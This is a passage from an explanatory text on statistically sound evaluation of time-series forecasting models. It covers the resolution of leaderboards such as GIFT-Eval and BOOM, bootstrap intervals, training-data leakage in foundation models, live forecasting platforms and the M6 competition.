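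*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) uses up to 20 windows for datasets with fewer than 10 series, up to 10 windows for those with 10 to 2,000 series, and one window for larger datasets. This saves computing time, but it assumes that having more series makes up for testing on fewer dates. If a single shock affects all 5,000 series in a dataset during their one shared window, the result may be no more reliable than one from a few dozen series.

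| | Data | Origins per series | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3 | 3,003 series | 1 | Several error measures, averaged over series |
| M4 | 100,000 series | 1 | Two error measures averaged over series, relative to a naive forecast |
| M5 | 42,840 series | 1 | Scaled errors, weighted by sales |
| GIFT-Eval | 144,000 series | 1 to 20 | Average rank over 97 configurations |
| fev-bench | 96 datasets | 1 to 20 | Win rate and skill score over 100 tasks |

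A configuration in GIFT-Eval is one dataset at one sampling frequency and horizon. The win rate in fev-bench is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins over all tasks and opponents, and it always orders models the same way as average rank. The skill score is 1 minus the geometric mean of the model's errors relative to the seasonal-naive forecast. With a geometric mean, halving the error on one task and doubling it on another cancel out. Both benchmarks average over windows before they compare models, so the published totals don't show whether a model won steadily or in one window.

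### The smallest difference a leaderboard can detect

Developers cite a high rank on these leaderboards as evidence that a model will do well on unseen data. The sample size for that claim is the number of datasets, which is small. Sikder and Pillutla (2026), in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, calculated the smallest difference detectable with such a sample.

GIFT-Eval's 97 configurations come from 28 datasets, four of which supply eight configurations each. A model that suits a dataset at one horizon tends to suit it at others, so the 97 results are not independent. The calculation for a pair of models runs as follows:

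1. Subtract one model's rank from the other's on each configuration and average the differences.
2. Estimate the standard error of that average from the variation between datasets, letting the configurations within a dataset move together.
3. Multiply the standard error by about 3.0. The product is the smallest true difference that a 5 percent test would detect 80 percent of the time. (With a large number of datasets the multiplier would be 2.80, as in the earlier power calculation.)

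Sikder and Pillutla call this the resolution, and they use its median over the nine pairs of neighbours in the top ten as the leaderboard's resolution. On 7 September 2026, GIFT-Eval had 128 entries and a resolution of 6.8 rank places. The median gap between neighbours was 0.91 places, and the top ten spanned 11.0 places.

| Places | Gap | Standard error | Smallest detectable difference | p-value |
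|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4.25 | 3.05 | 9.31 | 0.19 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.91 | 2.24 | 6.67 | 0.69 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.01 | 1.42 | 4.21 | 0.99 |
| 9 and 10 | 1.33 | 0.59 | 1.74 | 0.036 |

The leader's margin is three times the gap between the ninth and tenth entries, but only the smaller gap is significant before correction for multiple tests. The difference in rank between those two entries varies little from dataset to dataset, so its standard error is small. After a correction for testing nine pairs, neither gap is significant.

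The number of datasets needed to detect a typical gap follows from the pair at places 4 and 5:

28 × (2.80 × 2.24 / 0.91)² ≈ 1,330.

With unrounded inputs, the answer is 1,342 datasets, 48 times as many as GIFT-Eval has. That is probably too low, because results vary more between the fev-bench datasets that GIFT-Eval lacks. Smaller collections have the same problem. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found rankings "quite unstable" on benchmarks that combine series with text, which typically have fewer than 20 variables.

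By 13 November 2026, GIFT-Eval had 170 entries, a resolution of 17.28 places and a median gap of 0.48. Adding entries widens the range of ranks, but a third more entries can't alone make the resolution 2.5 times as large. The new top ten must also have less consistent results across datasets.

### Rankings that depend on other entries

Another weakness of average rank is that adding models to a comparison can reverse the order of two models already in it. Suppose X comes first, Y second and Z third on one dataset, while Y comes first, Z second and X third on another. Y leads with an average rank of 1.5, against 2.0 for X. If we add two models that finish between X and Y on the first dataset and behind all three on the second, Y drops to fourth on the first dataset and its average becomes 2.5. X's average is still 2.0, so X now leads, even though neither model's forecasts have changed.

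Sikder and Pillutla replayed the history of four leaderboards and found 43 such reversals between top-ten entries, in 31 of 226 updates. In one GIFT-Eval update, adding three entries completely reversed the order of three others, which had been only 0.26 rank places apart.

Ranking by the geometric mean of scaled errors avoids this, since each entry's score depends only on its own errors. On GIFT-Eval, neighbouring entries typically differ by 0.45 percent in error, while the smallest detectable difference is about 5 percent. But a few datasets can dominate this score. For 28 of the 45 pairs in the top ten, a single dataset accounted for more than half of the estimated variance. The usual test for the difference then gave false positives about 16 percent of the time instead of 5 percent, so the smallest detectable difference is only approximate. Sikder and Pillutla found one test that stayed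 close to the correct rate. It averages the differences within each dataset and applies a signed-rank test to the 28 dataset averages.

The choice of score also affects which forecaster to recommend. Under the average rank, three entries are either the leader or not significantly worse than it, and all three select or combine several forecasters for each series. Under the geometric mean, 16 entries meet that condition by the signed-rank test, including TimesFM-3, a single model whose weights anyone can download. Nine of the top ten entries have no declared code for reproducing their results, so a firm could reasonably start with TimesFM-3.

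### BOOM and the choice of independent unit

BOOM was the only leaderboard that could separate its top entries. It contains readings from monitored software systems, and according to *This Time is Different* (2025), its test covers the last 10 percent of each series with non-overlapping windows. Sikder and Pillutla first treated the 2,554 series as independent, then grouped them.

| Leaderboard | Independent units | Resolution ÷ median gap | Significant gaps, of 9 |
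|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval | 28 datasets | 7.5 | 1 |
| fev-bench | 39 families of datasets | 3.6 | 0 |
| Chronos Benchmark II | 19 sources | 19 | 0 |
| TIME | 39 datasets | 11 | 0 |
| BOOM | 2,554 series | 0.63 | 9 |
| BOOM | 36 groups by domain and type | 1.35 | 6 |
| BOOM | 23 groups by domain | 2.04 | 5 |

Grouping by domain makes the smallest detectable difference 3.2 times as large, as if the 2,554 series were only a few hundred independent ones. One domain also accounts for 44 percent of the results.

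The right grouping depends on what the reader wants to conclude. Someone who will forecast more series of the same kinds from the same monitoring service can treat each series as nearly independent, as long as outages don't affect many of them at once. Someone making a claim about a new kind of system should use the groups. BOOM samples only one field, so it offers little evidence about ice cream or hospital admissions under any grouping.

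### Why more windows don't replace more datasets

Suppose model A's true advantage over model B varies between datasets with variance τ², and each test window adds independent noise with variance σ². With G datasets and W windows in each, the variance of the average difference is

τ²/G + σ²/(GW).

Adding windows to each dataset shrinks only the σ² term. If τ and σ are both 6 rank places, 28 datasets with one window each give a standard error of 1.60. Twenty windows per dataset reduce it to 1.16, and no number of windows can bring it below 1.13. Doubling the number of datasets, with one window each, also gives 1.13. In practice, extra windows help less than this because neighbouring windows in a dataset share many of the same conditions.

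A firm choosing a model to forecast its own sales needs more test dates from its own dataset. Variation between datasets is irrelevant because the firm has only one.

Adding datasets can't remove an error common to all of them. Sikder and Pillutla reran four models on 70 GIFT-Eval configurations, giving each model only the last 512 observations instead of the longer history in its documentation. Forecast error rose by 15.3 percent for TimesFM-2.5 and Toto and by 6.2 percent for Moirai-2.0. Chronos-Bolt's 2.7 percent rise was not significant. On the same configurations, the errors of the top ten models spanned 11.8 percent. The leaderboards don't record how much history each model received. A standard error calculated from differences between datasets cannot include the effect of a setting that is the same on all of them.

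### When almost every difference is significant

Analysts who count windows as independent make the opposite mistake and find nearly every difference significant. *An Empirical Benchmark of Deep Time-Series Models for Smart Meter Energy Forecasting* (Kavoosighafi, Eidenskog and colleagues, 2026) compared nine neural and linear models on hourly electricity use in 560 London households, testing on the last tenth of about 14 months. If a window starts every hour, the test period contains roughly half a million overlapping windows across the households.

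The researchers tried 15 combinations of input length and horizon, and in each one a joint test rejected the hypothesis that the models were equally accurate (p < 0.001). In pairwise tests on samples of 5,000 windows, DLinear, the simplest model, was significantly worse than each of the others every time. But with a week of input and a one-day horizon, DLinear's mean absolute error was 0.199 kilowatt-hours and that of TiDE, a small neural network, was 0.198, a half-percent difference that would lead few utilities to change models.

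Kavoosighafi and colleagues recognised the problem and added a measure of effect size, the probability that one model has a larger error than another on a random window. For the London data, this probability always lay between 0.467 and 0.533, and they concluded that the nine models perform almost equally well. That conclusion is too strong, because the measure depends only on how often one model's error exceeds another's and ignores by how much. In the same week-of-input setting, FiLM's error was 8 percent higher than iTransformer's, yet the probability was only 0.525.

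QuitoBench, the benchmark by Xue and colleagues, has the same two problems. It contains 1,290 series of traffic on the Chinese payment platform Alipay. Its test window moves forward one step at a time, giving up to 1,489 windows per series, so at a horizon of 48 steps, neighbouring windows share 47 of their 48 targets. The best model, CrossFormer, beat the foundation model Chronos-2 with a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶.

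Xue and colleagues attribute such p-values to 232,200 evaluation instances, but that number counts every combination of series, model and setting. The p-values are of the size that tests on 1,290 series would give. All the series share the same final weeks, so if one event can affect much of the platform's traffic, even 1,290 overstates the number of independent observations.

CrossFormer's mean absolute error was 0.279, 11 percent lower than Chronos-2's 0.314. The paper calls the difference negligible because it averages only 0.067 standard deviations, but that figure is small because the differences vary so much between series. The ranking also depended on the number of past values used as input, which the overall average doesn't show. With 96 past values, the neural networks trained on Alipay data had errors 25 percent lower on average than the foundation models. With at least 576, the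 foundation models' errors were 15 percent lower.

A better report gives the difference between forecasters in terms that matter to the user, such as kilowatt-hours or money, with an interval based on the number of independent units.

### Resampling households and datasets

A clustered bootstrap produces such an interval. For the electricity data, the steps are:

1. Draw 560 households at random, allowing repeats. Keep all the windows from a household together.
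2. Recalculate the average loss difference between the two models.
3. Repeat 2,000 times and report the range of the middle 95 percent of the results.

Kavoosighafi and colleagues ran this check on 540 comparisons (36 pairs of models in each of the 15 combinations), and 453 remained significant. The difference between DLinear and TiDE was among those that remained significant in every combination, which shows that a real difference can be too small to matter.

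This bootstrap accounts for uncertainty from the choice of households but not from the choice of dates. All 560 households had the same weather and public holidays during the test, so a cold week that favoured one model appears in every resample. To generalise to other weeks, the analyst would also have to resample blocks of dates, keeping all households together within each block. A test of about six weeks contains too few blocks for a reliable estimate of that uncertainty.

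Resampling datasets works the same way, but it is unreliable with few datasets. Sikder and Pillutla simulated 28 datasets whose configurations were correlated and tested a bootstrap that required significance both when resampling whole datasets and when resampling single configurations. At a nominal 5 percent level, it gave false positives 6.0 to 9.5 percent of the time. Resampling only single configurations raised the rate to 10 to 35 percent, while a simple t-test on the 28 dataset averages kept it between 4.7 and 5.5 percent. The t-test weights every dataset equally, whereas GIFT-Eval gives more weight to datasets with more configurations.

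To compute its intervals, fev-bench averages each model's errors over the windows in each task, then resamples its 100 tasks with replacement 1,000 times. The intervals show how much a comparison of two models could change with a different selection of tasks. They also include noise from the test dates, as long as it is independent between tasks, because that noise increases the spread of results across tasks.

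The intervals do not account for shocks that affect many tasks on the same dates, or for the possibility that a model saw the test data in training. They are also probably too narrow, because they are computed as if the tasks were independent, although Sikder and Pillutla group them into 39 families. Each interval concerns only one pair, so a reader who picks out the most striking of many comparisons still needs to correct for having selected it.

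In the original comparison, Shchur and colleagues found that Chronos-2 significantly outperformed the other models, but found no clear winner between TiRex and TimesFM-2.5. By November 2026 the leaderboard had 40 entries, and Sikder and Pillutla found no significant difference between any two adjacent entries in the top ten.

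## Testing pretrained forecasters on data newer than their training

A foundation model can also do well on a benchmark because its training data included the test series, or other series that moved with them. Holding back the end of each series doesn't prevent this. In a rolling-origin evaluation of an ordinary model, the analyst refits the model at each origin and so controls which data it learns from, but a foundation model is already fitted. If its training data run to the end of 2024, a forecast from an origin in March 2020 uses parameters that may reflect the whole pandemic, even when the analyst gives the model no data from after that month.

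The earlier check for leaks replaces every value after the origin with nonsense and reruns the program. It doesn't detect leakage from pretraining because the rerun doesn't repeat the pretraining. Moving the origin back through more years, the usual remedy for a small test, also adds dates that the model may have been trained on. The bias usually favours the foundation model, so a win over the seasonal-naive forecast on old data is much harder to interpret than a loss, which is still informative.

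### Two forms of leakage

Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, distinguish direct leakage, where the training data included the test series itself, from indirect leakage, where it included related series covering the same dates. To assess direct leakage, they traced the datasets used for 22 foundation models and found 401, of which only 6 percent had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of the models.

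Data used to pretrain one model are often used to test another. Lag-Llama and Timer were pretrained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand, and Chronos and TimesFM were tested on it as supposedly unseen data. Renaming hides such overlaps. The dataset called "Electricity" in two collections is "ECL" in a third, and a subset of the Australian data circulates under another name with its values divided by 1,000. In documented cases, overlap between training and test data improved test scores by more than 50 percent.

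Meyer and colleagues illustrate indirect leakage with an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid. The model trained only on bus, road and train series, then forecast metro ridership in 2024. Its mean absolute error was 439 when the training series stopped before the test period and 248 when they continued through it.

Nearly all the training series in the Madrid experiment were closely related to the target. To test whether a leak would matter if it made up a smaller share of the training data, Meyer and colleagues trained a small neural network on 484 series, including seven stock indices, and forecast the S&P 500 through 2020. Extending the seven indices from the end of 2019 to the end of 2020 added less than 1 percent to the training data. This lowered the mean absolute error up to 1 May from about 217 to 190, but made almost no difference afterwards. The network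 with the extra data did better in eight of ten runs, which shows that a small leak can matter. But the runs differed only in their random seeds, so they all cover the same crash and can't show how much a small leak usually matters.

Meyer and colleagues propose two requirements:

- Developers may train on any data they like, so the benchmark's organisers must find test data that no training set could plausibly contain.
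- Every scored target must be later than the latest training date of any model in the comparison.

When the training dates are known, meeting the second requirement largely ensures the first, since nobody can train on observations that don't exist yet. Meyer and colleagues also want analysts to treat hourly and daily versions of the same series as related, so training on one and testing on the other over the same dates counts as leakage.

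They acknowledge that the size of the problem is still unmeasured. Researchers have shown a significant effect of direct contamination only in isolated cases, and the effect of indirect leakage on real foundation models is largely unknown. Measuring it would require pretraining the same large model with and without the overlapping data. Removing the leakage might therefore leave the existing leaderboard rankings much the same or change them greatly.

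### How little data the cutoff leaves

The second requirement can leave a very short test. *TS-Arena* (2025), which describes a live forecasting platform from the same research group, lists the publication dates of its models. These dates can stand in for training cutoffs, because training must end before a model comes out. If an analyst compares several of these models on data up to the end of 2025, the test has to start after the newest model's publication date.

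| Newest model in the comparison | Published in 2025 | Days left in 2025 | Separate 3-day paths | Separate 28-day paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 29 May | 217 | 72 | 7 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 15 September | 108 | 36 | 3 |
| Chronos-2 | 17 October | 76 | 25 | 2 |
| Moirai 2 | 12 November | 50 | 16 | 1 |

Adding Moirai 2 shortens the test period for every model from 217 days to 50 and leaves out the summer. Only one 28-day forecast fits in 50 days without overlap, so the evaluation is again a single-origin test.

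The problem is worse with monthly data. By early December 2026, only twelve full months had passed since Moirai 2 came out. In the ice-cream example, the worse model came out ahead 19 percent of the time over twelve independent months, and a reliable test needed more than ten years of data. TimesFM 2.5 replaced TimesFM 2.0 after nine months. Adding more series can't fully make up for the short test period, because they all cover the same few months.

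An analyst can recover some data by setting the start date separately for each pair of models. Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM 2.0 both came out before 2025, so a comparison of those two can use all of 2025. The results for different pairs then cover different periods. If the developers disclose the training cutoffs, the test can also include the months between cutoff and publication.

### Lodging forecasts before the outcome exists

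Instead of searching for unseen history, organisers can collect forecasts now and wait. A live test is a rolling-origin evaluation whose origin moves with the calendar:

1. At a fixed time, the organiser opens a round and gives every model the same history up to that moment.
2. Each model submits its forecasts before a deadline, which falls before the next observation.
3. The organiser stores the forecasts and rejects any that arrive late.
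4. Once the outcomes are in, the organiser scores all the models on them and adds the results to the record. (Anyone who watches this record for a winner needs the sequential methods described earlier.)
5. Further rounds open on schedule, often while earlier forecasts are still waiting for their outcomes.

On *TS-Arena*, for example, the round for hourly German electricity generation is open from 21:00 to 21:59 UTC each day and takes forecasts for the following three days. For data at 15-minute intervals, entrants have only 14 minutes to submit. *Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to activity on the software-hosting site GitHub, such as new issues and code changes. *LiveHouse-TS* draws on many public sources, from river levels to Wikipedia page views.

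| | *Impermanent* | *TS-Arena* | *LiveHouse-TS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 400 GitHub repositories | 186 energy series | 17 datasets from 11 fields |
| New forecasts | Daily, weekly or monthly | 14 rounds a day | At a rate set for each dataset |
| Horizons | One day to one month | One or three days | One minute to five years |
| First published ranking | Up to 12 February 2026 | Backtest of 2025 | June 2026 |
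| Late entrants | No stated rule | Compared in shared rounds only | No earlier targets, and a provisional status at first |

A deadline protects the test only if the outcome is still unknown at that point, and a value can become public earlier or later than the date on the observation. *LiveHouse-TS* therefore records when each input became public and excludes any that appeared after the forecast origin. The day-ahead electricity prices on *TS-Arena* may already be known when forecasting begins. European auctions normally set the next day's prices around midday, and the 15-minute price round opens at 14:00 UTC, so an outside entrant might be able to look up some of the "future" prices. The platform's own reference models receive only past values.

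### What the first rankings show

In the *Impermanent* ranking, four foundation models finished ahead of seven simpler methods. TimesFM led clearly in probability forecasts, with an average rank of 2.0 against 4.2 for the next model, but was level with TiRex in point forecasts. The schedule allows at most five completed forecast dates at any frequency by 12 February, so Garza and colleagues are right to expect the order to change.

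The 2025 results from *TS-Arena* cover more than 5,000 rounds, but they are a backtest, in which the organisers ran the models on past data. Each model could enter from its publication date, whatever its training cutoff. The published round counts match this rule for the German data but not for the Finnish data. At two Finnish rounds a day, there would be 152 between Chronos-2's publication and the end of the year, but the table lists 439, which suggests that some of them predate its publication.

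*TS-Arena* ranks models by Elo rating, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into points. A model rated D points above another should win a share

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of their rounds. Chronos-2 came first with 1289, ahead of TiRex with 1270 and the seasonal-naive forecast with 922. It should therefore beat the seasonal-naive forecast in 89 percent of rounds but TiRex in only 53 percent.

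The platform's confidence intervals are less useful than they appear, because they measure only how much the order of the rounds affects the ratings. The organisers calculate them by replaying the same rounds in 500 random orders, which doesn't show how the ratings might change with other rounds. The organisers expect the intervals to narrow as a model completes more rounds, but the interval is 182 points wide for the largest Chronos-Bolt model after 5,090 rounds and 183 points wide for Moirai 2 after 1,150.

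*LiveHouse-TS* reported that Chronos-2, which led three static benchmarks, ranked seventh of eight foundation models for probability forecasts in June 2026, while Moirai 2 ranked first. The paper attributes this to changing conditions, but its tables suggest the models may have been scored differently. For Bitcoin prices, Chronos-2 had a lower root mean squared error than Moirai 2 (484 against 569), but its probability score, where lower is better, was 14 times as high. Several classical methods had similarly high scores. Different scaling or different scored dates would explain such a gap better than poor forecasts would.

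In a later snapshot, which compared models only on forecasts they had in common, Chronos-2 ranked first for probability forecasts and Moirai 2 third, so the reversal is doubtful. In that snapshot's overall ranking, Chronos-2 had an average win rate of 0.671 and TiRex 0.668. In the four weekly rankings mentioned earlier, the lead passed among Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM 2.5 and TabPFN-TS.

### Models that join late

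A model that joins in October is tested on different weather and markets from one that joined in January, so their average errors aren't comparable. In the *TS-Arena* results for hourly German generation, Chronos-2 has the highest Elo rating, 1362, and a mean scaled error of 0.851. A version of TinyTimeMixer has a lower error, 0.837, but a rating of only 1056. Chronos-2's average error covers only 76 days of autumn and winter, while TinyTimeMixer's covers the whole year. This difference in seasons probably explains much of why the two measures rank the models differently.

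*TS-Arena* avoids this problem in its ratings by counting a win or loss only when both models took part in the round. *LiveHouse-TS* also compares models on shared forecasts and never scores a new model on targets from before it joined. It counts a comparison only once the two models share at least 30 completed forecasts, from five datasets and seven days. A model needs comparisons that count against three opponents for an official rank and is provisional until then.

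These thresholds prevent a ranking based on a few hours of lucky forecasts. Meeting them makes a comparison fair but does not guarantee precision, because seven days of data cover only one week of weather.

### The M6 contest

The M6 contest tested forecasters live before most of these models existed. Teams made forecasts for 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds on twelve dates, four weeks apart, from March 2022 to January 2023 (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023, *The M6 forecasting competition*). They gave the probability that each asset's return would rank in each fifth of the 100 assets, and they also chose a portfolio. The forecasting benchmark gave every fifth a probability of 20 percent, and the investment benchmark held equal amounts of all 100 assets.

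Of the 163 teams that took part from the start, 38 beat the forecasting benchmark over the year, 47 beat the investment benchmark, and 11 beat both. Three teams beat the forecasting benchmark in all twelve periods. If every team had an even chance of beating it in each period, independently of the other periods and teams, the expected number of such teams would be 163/2¹² = 0.04, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation for all three. No team beat the investment benchmark in all twelve periods.

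Another 63 teams joined later. They could win quarterly prizes but not the main ones, which required a submission on the first date. If a team missed a date, its previous submission stayed in use. Only 26 of the original 163 teams submitted something new on all twelve dates, and 39 never updated their first entry. On the last date, 42.5 percent of the entries in use were more than six months old. The share of teams that beat the benchmark therefore reflects lost interest as well as forecasting ability. All five winners of the forecasting prizes updated their entries every time.

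Makridakis and colleagues concluded that a single year was too short to separate skill from luck in the investment results. Staněk (2024), in *M6 Investment Challenge*, tested whether all the teams could have had the same expected Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk). With 163 teams and one year of data, the standard test rejected equality in every simulation where the teams were equal. Bootstrapped critical values brought that rate close to the intended 5 percent, and with them the M6 data gave a p-value of 0.926.

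The best results could therefore be due to luck, although one year would also be too short to reveal moderate differences in skill. *Benchmarking M6 Competitors* (2024) compared the teams with 1,000 random portfolios containing only bets on price rises. These had higher Sharpe ratios than most teams but never matched the winners. This doesn't contradict Staněk, whose random portfolios also included bets on price falls, so their results varied more.

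Staněk also showed that a team with no skill could improve its chance of winning by adjusting its bets to the current standings, which M6 updated daily. An organiser who wants to measure ability may therefore prefer to hide the standings until the end.

### Questions that take years to answer

The small lead of Chronos-2 over TiRex shows how long a live test can take. To distinguish a win rate of 52.7 percent from 50 percent with 80 percent power, an analyst needs

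(2.80 × 0.5 / 0.0273)² ≈ 2,630

independent rounds. At 14 rounds a day, that would take about six months if every round were independent. If all the rounds on one day counted as a single observation, it would take seven years. The truth lies in between, because the rounds cover several countries but often share weather or prices. By the end, developers would probably have replaced both models.

*LiveHouse-TS* includes annual economic figures with a five-year horizon, so a complete forecast path cannot be scored until five years after it is made. A live test also cannot show how a model would perform during a pandemic or a financial crisis until one occurs.

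*TS-Arena* publishes its past rounds every quarter so that researchers can test new models without a long wait. They may use these rounds only for models whose training data end before the first round scored. Each archive therefore becomes unusable for newer models, and researchers must again choose between a short test on recent data and a long wait.

A firm can set up its own live test by running the candidates alongside its current method and saving each forecast before the outcome is known. It can also backtest them on its own sales records, which are unlikely to be in any public training set. Information can still leak indirectly, because a model may have learned from public electricity data about a heatwave that also affected the firm's sales. The firm should therefore give most weight to dates after the newest model's training cutoff.
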